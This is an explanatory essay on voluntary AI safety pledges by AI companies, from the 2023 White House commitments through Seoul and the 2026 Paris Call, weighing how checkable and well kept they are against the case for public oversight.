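# Voluntary Safety Pledges by AI Companies and the Case for Public Oversight

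## Ziegler's 2024 call for caution and public oversight

Voluntary safety pledges are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, guard and release their most capable systems. No law requires these pledges. A company might promise to check a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or to protect it from theft. Companies have made such promises at international summits, including Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Supporters see pledges as a quick way to start safety practices in a field that changes faster than legislation. Critics doubt that companies will keep their promises once doing so becomes expensive.

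On 4 June 2024, Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that the development of transformative AI "should be done in a context that encourages caution and public oversight". Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The Cold Takes blog post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* uses the term similarly, for AI capable enough to have "world-changing consequences".

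The sentence is mild, but the oversight it described hardly existed. In *OpenAI #8* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz collected posts from the time by several former OpenAI employees. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that there was "little to no oversight over this technology" and that society relied on the companies to govern themselves.

Ziegler, who called for oversight of AI companies, has spent much of his career working for them. He worked on safety at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that he then led a team at the safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and later joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

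His post came out on the same day as an open letter that he and Kokotajlo had helped to organise. In the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked companies to protect staff who report risks and to give up non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees from criticising the company.

### What Ziegler told reporters

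In an Associated Press interview that Newsday carried, Ziegler said that AI development was "moving fast" and that there were strong incentives to "barrel ahead without adequate caution". He had not been afraid to speak up during his own years at OpenAI. His worry in 2024 was that the race to sell the technology was pushing OpenAI and its competitors to disregard the risks. He was "less interested in scolding OpenAI", he said, than in getting all the frontier AI companies to increase oversight and transparency. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier companies are the ones that build them.)

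Ziegler had been gone from OpenAI for about three years when he said this, so his view of the race in 2024 was largely an outsider's inference. His firsthand account was more limited. "We started out with a really clear vision for safety research," he told the Australian outlet Capital Brief in *'Our vision became less clear'*, and he said that vision faded over time. He left the year before ChatGPT came out. If his memory is right, the loss of focus began before there was a mass market to compete for, which suggests that the race for customers doesn't fully explain it.

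Kokotajlo, who quit in 2024, was harsher, telling the AP that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly" and that OpenAI and others had bought into moving fast and breaking things. The two men organised the same letter, but their complaints suggest different remedies. New leaders might fix the problem if it lies in the attitude of one company's leaders, or customers could go elsewhere, but changing the leadership at one company won't do much if the problem is the situation that every company is in.

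OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff concerns, and that it would keep engaging with governments. None of that contradicts Ziegler, since a company with a hotline can still be racing its competitors.

### The argument, step by step

Put together from the post and the interviews, Ziegler's case runs roughly like this:

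1. AI may become transformative, so a serious mistake in building or releasing it could hurt people far beyond the company and its customers.
2. The companies that build it compete with one another, and one that stops to check loses ground to those that carry on.
3. Good intentions inside a company do not remove that pressure.
4. So the caution has to come from the setting in which the companies work, and part of that setting should be oversight by the public.

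If the first premise is true, the usual way of making products safe might not be enough. Carmakers and drug companies learn a good deal from failures. People get hurt, lawsuits follow, and the companies improve the next version. That works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. The signatories of the open letter listed risks that run from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". A reader can accept the premise without accepting the most extreme of these risks, but a reader who expects AI to have only ordinary software faults has little reason to go on to the second step.

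The second premise describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies each have a new model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers and perhaps its best researchers. So each company gains by releasing now, whether or not its rival waits, even though both would prefer that both wait.

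Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 industry employees had signed a petition in support of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, usually by agreement among companies or states. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically drop out of the race alone. Ziegler is listed among them in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which copied the list from the petition's website. They are in a position to know whether a lab can slow down alone, but the belief that it can't is also a comfortable one for an AI company's staff.

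The dilemma applies more strongly to some harms than to others. Competition can reward safety when the buyer would suffer the harm. A bank, for example, will pay for an AI system that takes care not to leak its customers' data. The dilemma is strongest for harms to people who bought nothing, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone else's model made easier. Kokotajlo had those people in mind when he wrote that the public "will bear the brunt of these dangers".

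Ziegler is a decent witness for the third premise because he could speak freely and had no grievance about being silenced, yet still saw the vision for safety become less clear. Carroll Wainwright, another signatory, had only just left OpenAI. He called it a company "full of thoughtful, dedicated, mission-driven individuals", but worried that its commercial arm could not put the mission first when the incentive to maximise profit was so strong. Two former employees are a small sample, and both had chosen to sign a critical letter. A well-meaning company may well accept some delay, but the premise holds if nobody can count on it to do so when the delay gets costly.

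The argument is loosest in its conclusion. If competition causes the problem, the remedy has to cover the competitors together. That supports a shared restraint but not yet a legal one, because the companies could in principle agree among themselves to wait the extra three months. Ziegler's call for "public oversight" goes further than the premises. Public oversight here means that people answerable to the public have the power to see what a company does and to correct it. Ziegler's sentence doesn't specify who these people would be. They might work for a new agency or an existing regulator, and they might have the power to stop a release or only to ask for documents.

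The sentence also does not rule out pledges. Although the open letter of the same day discussed the lack of government oversight, it called on companies to commit to a set of principles, which meant more pledges. That was probably the quickest thing to ask for in June 2024. The alternative is a binding rule, a legal duty that a company cannot drop on its own and that carries a penalty for breach. Ziegler's post leaves open whether the caution he wanted requires binding rules or whether good enough pledges could supply it.

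### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher and another signatory, described the weak point of pledges the same day in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduced. He wrote that voluntary public commitments were the main way for AI companies to give the public any assurance, but that the public had no good way to tell whether a company was keeping them and that the company had no incentive to be transparent about it.

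Hilton's example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework, a company's own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Such policies use if-then rules. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that these rules are appealing because people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree now on what a company should do if it arrives. The "if" is a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can give a novice real help with making a biological weapon, it will keep the model in-house until certain protections are in place.

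Hilton called the framework's text "well-drafted and thorough", but he worried about the people who had to carry it out. OpenAI was under great commercial pressure, and if managers gave the testing team too little time, the team might have little recourse. Nobody outside the company could learn this by reading the framework. An employee who noticed a broken commitment could report it only to the company itself.

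This weakens a pledge because, over time, it puts the company that takes the pledge most seriously at the greatest disadvantage. Suppose two companies have identical frameworks, but one gives its testers six weeks while the other gives them four days and ships on schedule. Both then announce that testing is complete. A customer or a minister who reads the two announcements can't tell which company tested carefully, so the careful one gets no credit for its weeks of delay.

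Ziegler made nearly the same point to CNN. According to AIWI, he said it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its commitments on safety evaluations. He also said that employees needed "the right culture and processes" to raise concerns. This is usually called safety culture, and it is even harder to see from outside than a testing schedule. It consists of the habits, incentives and decision rights that determine whether an organisation acts on signs of danger.

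Hilton's claim is too strong if he meant it to cover every pledge, because anyone can check whether a company has published what it promised to publish. By September 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would have if-then frameworks ready in time for a summit in France the following year, and a journalist could quickly find out which of them had released one. Promises about a company's internal conduct are harder to check, and they include most of the promises that would matter in an emergency.

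Companies do report on themselves. Before the summit, OpenAI released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which it said it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits and described its progress. Such a report can contain useful facts, but the company chose which ones to include, and a company that had done less than it promised could have written the same opening page. An independent audit is meant to address this problem by having a party the company does not control check its conduct against a stated standard.

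### The five jobs of regulation

Hilton's complaint is about visibility, which is only part of what a working regulation provides. Such a regulation does five jobs, which are a fair test for any proposed substitute. Laws can also fail this test if their wording is vague or nobody inspects. Passing it doesn't make a rule wise, because a rule could do all five jobs well and still address the wrong danger.

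Suppose a company promises to test every new model before release for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. To work as a regulation would, that promise has to meet the following conditions.

1. *Set a checkable duty.* Two strangers who look at the same evidence should agree on whether the company did what it promised. That means saying which tests it will run, when it will run them and what result counts as a failure. If the promise is only to test "appropriately", no one can ever show that the company broke it.

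2. *Reach every relevant company.* If four companies test and a fifth does not, the fifth gets its model out first, and the danger reaches the public anyway. This is Ziegler's second premise at work. A duty that falls only on volunteers gives an advantage to whoever declines to volunteer.

3. *Reveal conduct to outsiders.* Someone beyond the company's control has to see the test results, and also how much time and staff the testers had. This need not mean publishing everything. A regulator can read the results in confidence, which matters when the results themselves might help a weapon-maker.

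4. *Attach a cost to breach.* The obvious costs are fines and court orders. Bad publicity is a cost as well, and sometimes an effective one: Newsday noted that outrage on social media had recently led OpenAI to release former employees from its non-disparagement agreements. But publicity works only if someone finds out and enough people care. OpenAI's exit paperwork was a simple story about money and silence. A testing period that was two weeks too short would be a much harder thing to get angry about.

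5. *Stop the bound party from changing the duty alone.* Say the company learns in March that its new model fails the test. If the test exists only in the company's own policy, the company can rewrite the policy in April and release the model in May, quite openly, without breaking its word at any point. A company under a legal duty can lobby to weaken the law, and many do. But it has to persuade someone else first.

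## What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 seven American companies made the first major set of AI safety pledges to a government, and they meant to keep them until a law took over. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using both staff and outsiders who attack the model to find its faults (this is called red-teaming);
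2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. invest in security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults;
5. develop watermarks or similar ways to show that sound or pictures came from AI;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can do and where it fails;
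7. prioritise research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promise to publish reports is the easiest to check, while the promise to help with climate change and cancer barely restrains the companies. Several others use vague verbs. A company could claim to have kept a promise to "work toward" sharing information after one meeting, or a promise to "invest in" security after one small purchase. The watermark promise covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermark, and it sets no date for developing one.

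O'Brien and Miller, who covered the announcement for the Associated Press, reported that some of the pledges called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria in the pledges for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions to score the signatories. One is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which honest scorers could still disagree about.

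### Which models the 2023 pledges covered

The promises were narrowed further by their scope. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already on the market, so the testing promise did not cover the chatbots people were using when the companies signed. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concluded that the pledges would apply only to the next generation of models.

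It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the time of each new release. On the first reading, the pledge covers every later model from a signatory that is stronger than GPT-4. On the second, it covers only those stronger than every model already on the market. If the best model on sale scores 80 on a general test of ability and a rival launches one that scores 78, the rival would not have to red-team its model under the second reading, even though that model is nearly as capable and might have weaker protections.

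The White House changed the clause that September, when eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares a new model with the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made sense for companies that might never lead the industry and so might never have had to do anything under the first version. The rival with the score of 78 is now covered, provided its own previous best was lower. But the new wording lets a company release a model slightly weaker than its flagship, perhaps a cheap version that millions of people will use, without red-teaming it.

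The September text also has more qualifiers. Companies were to give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to treat red-teaming as essential in a way consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". Privacy laws are a reasonable limit, but contracts are a stranger one because a company negotiates its own and could sign one that stops it from sharing what it finds.

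Apple became the sixteenth company to join the voluntary pledges in July 2024. The White House described them as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). By then the same pledges applied to companies in quite different businesses. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to guard model weights is poorly suited to a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

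### Pledges as a bridge to law

Under the July text, the companies intended to honour the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. OpenAI reprinted this statement on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*, so it was not just the government's gloss. In its introduction to the pledges, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Two months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as "an important bridge to government action".

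The people who negotiated the first pledges did not present them as a replacement for regulation, but they left the transition to regulation vague. The companies only "intend" to keep the commitments in force until legislation replaces them, with no date and no fallback in case Congress never acts. A signatory could also lobby against that legislation without breaking its pledge. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had followed the pledges, while the pledges stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues note. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

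Around the same time, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, developed an international code of conduct for AI developers through the Japan-led Hiroshima Process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes this code and the White House pledges as forerunners of the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. The code is also voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

### The Seoul promise to stop

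Sixteen companies, from a wider range of places than the White House group, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government, which ran the summit with South Korea, highlighted signatories from the United States, China and the Middle East. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai.

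The signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they had reduced it enough. They also promised to explain how they planned to keep each model below those thresholds. If they could not keep a model below them, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

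The Seoul commitments go well beyond the White House pledges of 2023, because the signatories accepted that a bad enough test result should stop them from releasing a model. A company could have kept every White House pledge and still released a model that its own tests had found dangerous, as long as it published a report of the finding.

However, the companies did not agree on how bad a result would have to be for them to stop. Each promised to set its own thresholds in the safety framework it would publish before the summit in France, so readers have to check each company's framework to learn what it has promised to stop for.

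### From a test score to a halt

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most of the frameworks rely on if-then rules, which require a particular protection if a model has a particular dangerous ability.

For example, a hypothetical company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, so it writes 100 laboratory-planning problems as a test. People with no training in biology solve 30 of them with an ordinary search engine. The company promises in its framework that if such people can solve 60 or more with the model's help, it will release the model only behind a filter that blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests.

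1. *Capability test.* The company gives the new model to a group of untrained people, who solve 66 of the problems.
2. *Threshold.* The score is above 60, so the rule applies. With a score of 45, the company could have released the model with its usual protections.
3. *Required safeguard.* Testers disguise 1,000 dangerous requests and send them to the model. The filter blocks 940, or 94%, which is too few.
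4. *Halt.* The company keeps the model back while its engineers work on the filter. When the testers return, the filter blocks 993 requests and the release goes ahead. If the engineers had never got past 94%, the model would have stayed unreleased.

The filter guards against misuse by customers, but not by a thief who copies the weights and runs the model without it. Many frameworks therefore also require tighter security as a model becomes more dangerous, and some have a higher threshold that applies during development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The invented company might set a higher threshold at 85 problems and pause training at that point until it had secured the weights.

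In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no condition for halting development, though all four companies had signed the promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risk they could not keep below the threshold.

### Where the wording leaves room

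The invented rule is easy to apply because it has numbers in it. Real thresholds are mostly descriptions. METR quotes four companies on roughly the same danger, a model that helps people without much expertise to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

| Company and level | Who gets the help | How much help crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Enough to "significantly help" |
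| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical only) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance beyond the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | A "medium-skilled actor", for example with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" with a known threat |

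A model that talked a beginner through making a minor known toxin might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Even people at the same company could disagree about whether the same test results showed "meaningful" help, because somebody has to decide which score counts as meaningful. Microsoft defended descriptive thresholds in its framework by saying they "offer important flexibility" while the science is young. That is a fair point about the tests, since a fixed exam from 2023 would probably be useless by now.

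The effort put into a test also affects its result. Suppose the untrained people in the example solve only 58 problems, but a tester thinks they would have solved 63 if the model had been given better instructions. A manager with a launch date has a reason to accept the 58. METR found that seven of the twelve companies had said they intended to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

The Seoul text is similarly loose, and uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times. Companies must assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that it doesn't need to check during training. The text could have been more specific. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose before a training run, including the start and end dates, the computing power it expects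 to use, how capable it expects the model to be and whether that would approach a risk threshold.

The Seoul text does not define "severe" either, although the whole commitment is about severe risks. One company could reserve the word for thousands of deaths while another applies it to a week-long failure of a hospital network. The promise to stop applies when mitigations "cannot be applied". A company whose engineers believe they will find a fix next month can keep developing a model that is over the threshold today and argue that it has kept its promise.

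Companies may continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so they make this judgment themselves. They agreed to assign roles and responsibilities, but the text doesn't specify whether the final decision belongs to a safety team, the chief executive or the board. It doesn't require outside judges either. Companies need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing the risks.

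The need for flexibility is a weaker excuse for not saying who could stop a release. Nobody knew in 2024 what the best test for a dangerous model would look like in 2026, but a company could have said on the day it signed who would have that power. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they published an update with their reasons. This would let the hypothetical company raise its threshold from 60 to 70 after seeing the score of 66.

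### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted leaders and AI executives for a new declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The next day's list, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The Canadian page described the declaration as open to new endorsements, which could explain the added countries but not the missing company.

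The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary took part in the talks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. Amazon and xAI are not listed as signatories or as non-signatories. Of the sixteen companies that made the original promise in Seoul, only five signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the new signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, are far from the frontier of AI development. Without Google, the pledge can't do much about the race between Google and OpenAI.

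The signatories agreed to work on a common way of evaluating frontier models, to publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Common evaluations would help with the problem in the table above, where each company describes the same danger differently. The text was still unsettled, however. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, as does the Dutch copy, but the word is missing from the Canadian copy.

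Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could cite its existing practices as a reason not to allow more. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment could matter if governments adopt demanding standards, but it does not yet require anything in a country that has no standards.

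The declaration has no shared limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties. The French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. Its most concrete promise is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but they did not agree on what would require them to use these mechanisms.

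## How far the promises were kept

By the end of 2024, there was public evidence that the average signatory of the White House pledges had done about half of what it promised. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The scores depend on what each company chose to publish about its conduct, which can differ a good deal from what it did.

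Each question takes its wording from one of the eight pledges, and answering them all for 16 companies produced 480 answers. Two researchers worked independently, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team discussed the other 117. The team accepted only material that the companies had released, so neither a leak nor a newspaper investigation could change a score. A "yes" meant the researchers had found enough evidence, while a "no" could mean that a company had failed to do something or only that it had not written about it.

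### From three questions to a percentage

The promise to protect model weights had the lowest scores. It consists of three questions, which OpenAI's documents answered like this:

1. *Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment?* Yes. OpenAI described research environments that it had built with the security of its models in mind.
2. *Does it have a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them?* No. The researchers found no evidence of one.
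3. *Does it limit access to staff whose jobs require it?* Yes. OpenAI described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including the weights.

OpenAI passed two of the three questions, which gave it a score of 67%. Anthropic also scored 67%, but with different answers. It passed the first two questions because it had listed its security controls and mentioned an insider risk programme. It failed the third because it discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to the weights. One more sentence in Anthropic's policy could have raised its score to 100% without any change to its security.

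The paper's headline average for this promise is 17%, with eleven companies at zero. Elsewhere the paper gives 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which does not build frontier models as far as the researchers know. Their tables therefore give it full marks by default, while the 17% average counts it as a zero. Both choices are defensible, but it's odd that the scoring method alone can move a company from the bottom to the top.

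Points given by default also inflate the highest score, 92% for watermarks and similar ways of marking AI content. Anthropic received all four points for this promise because its models did not produce sound or pictures. Among the eight companies whose models did, the average was still high, at 84%.

### What a zero means

Only one of the eight promises, to publish reports on new models, required a company to tell the public anything. A company could guard its model weights well and still score zero if it wrote nothing about how it did so. It might have a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Adobe red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but got a "no" for internal red-teaming because the researchers could not tell which dangers the tests covered.

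Secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems, because for each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, apparently without revealing much sensitive information. The companies that scored zero could probably have done the same.

Some scores are probably too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers also had to take the companies' descriptions of themselves at face value. OpenAI's 83% therefore means that an outsider could find OpenAI documents to support 25 of the 30 points, not that OpenAI kept 83% of its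 promises.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building some of the most capable models and had reasons to test them whether or not they signed anything. Inflection, which also signed in July, scored only 37%. The first group's two-month head start probably doesn't explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to keep their promises before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

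The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership alone could earn a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points are worth about 7 percentage points.

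### Counting the published frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France is much easier to check. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so, and it still counted twelve that December. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) likewise reported in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty signatories had not honoured the commitment.

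These counts cover twenty signatories because four companies joined the original sixteen after the summit. Two of the four, Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks, and the other two, 01.AI and MiniMax, did not. Ten of the original sixteen had a framework. The six without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

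The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each of the original sixteen companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitment, and found that ten had not. The ten included Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list of companies with frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft at first. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

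An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, and that the number had more than doubled during 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) summarised this as 12 companies publishing frameworks in 2025. That can't be right for all 12, because Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023.

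The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides newer evidence on some of the missing companies. It covered nine companies and found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in June 2026, more than two years after promising one. METR's figure from December 2025 remains the latest full count.

| Result | Companies counted | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
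| 6 of 16 | The original Seoul signatories | Fulfil every part of the pledge in public, by February 2025 (The Midas Project) |
| 10 of 16 | The original Seoul signatories | Publish a framework, by December 2025 (METR) |
| 12 of 20 | All Seoul signatories | Publish a framework, by December 2025 (METR) |
| 5 of 9 | Leading developers, two of which never signed | Publish a framework, by June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |

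A missing framework is better evidence of a broken promise than a score of zero for weight security, because the companies had promised to publish their frameworks. Mistral might have excellent safety practices that nobody outside the company has seen, but it still missed the deadline to publish.

Publication is a low bar, however, because the signatories had also promised to set thresholds for severe risks. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks; Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Cohere's framework deals with harms such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems, but most are much less severe than the catastrophes the Seoul text addressed. If only frameworks with capability thresholds count, the total for the original sixteen signatories falls from ten to eight. That standard may be a little harsh, since a company could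 in principle define an intolerable risk without naming a capability.

### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, read the twelve documents much more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

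All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. A nuclear regulator, for instance, might set this at less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. An outsider can ask whether a given threshold is strict enough to meet a limit like that, but a promise only to keep risk "acceptable" gives them nothing to compare the threshold with. Most companies also scored near zero on plans to look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

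Aviation had decades of crashes to learn from and frontier AI is only a few years old, so an AI company might object that these standards are unfair. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may be natural for so young a field, and respond by comparing the companies with one another. They found that a company that matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

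Suppose there were three criteria with equal weight. One company scores 80%, 0% and 10%, for an average of 30%. Another scores 0%, 50% and 10%, for an average of 20%. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 80%, 50% and 10%, for an average of about 47%, without inventing anything. The 54% is calculated the same way, from 65 criteria and twelve companies.

This is good evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks today, at least one commitment at a time, but weaker evidence that any one company could keep all of those commitments together. The room for improvement was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best practices would score 75% there, while the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries,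 while methods for measuring AI risk are still being developed.

SaferAI's researchers scored whether a commitment was present in the text, not how good it was or whether anyone had carried it out, so the 18% is not a rate of compliance. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or run careful tests that it had never described. Companies also hadn't promised in Seoul to meet the standards of nuclear power, and the researchers built their criteria on a risk management scheme that SaferAI's own Siméon Campos had helped write.

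The sample also leaves out the worst cases. The eight signatories without a framework had no text to score, so the median describes only the companies with a framework. Counting the eight as zeros would pull the median well below 18%.

Stelling and colleagues found many commitments in these frameworks too vague for an outsider to check, including statements that a company "may consider" a pause. This helps explain why nobody has produced a reliable compliance rate for the frameworks.

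### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its July 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. The best overall grade was a C+, and three companies failed.

| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
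| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table has a C, which fits the way it graded everyone else. A C+ starts at 2.3.)

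The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Seven outside experts each graded the domains closest to their expertise. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Robert Trager of Oxford University and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain grades.

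The panel had no fixed weights for the indicators, so two experts could read the same evidence about a company and weight it differently. Readers can't tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed on Meta's D+ or split between a C and an F, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues used a cruder method but published every answer with a reason, so anyone who disagrees can change an answer and recalculate.

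The institute also campaigns for stricter AI rules, and this affects what its index rewards. The indicators include whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They also include how the company has engaged with proposed safety regulation and whether it answered the institute's own survey. At least one grader is also an advocate. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. A reader who thinks such rules would do more harm than good has reason to discount some of the grades.

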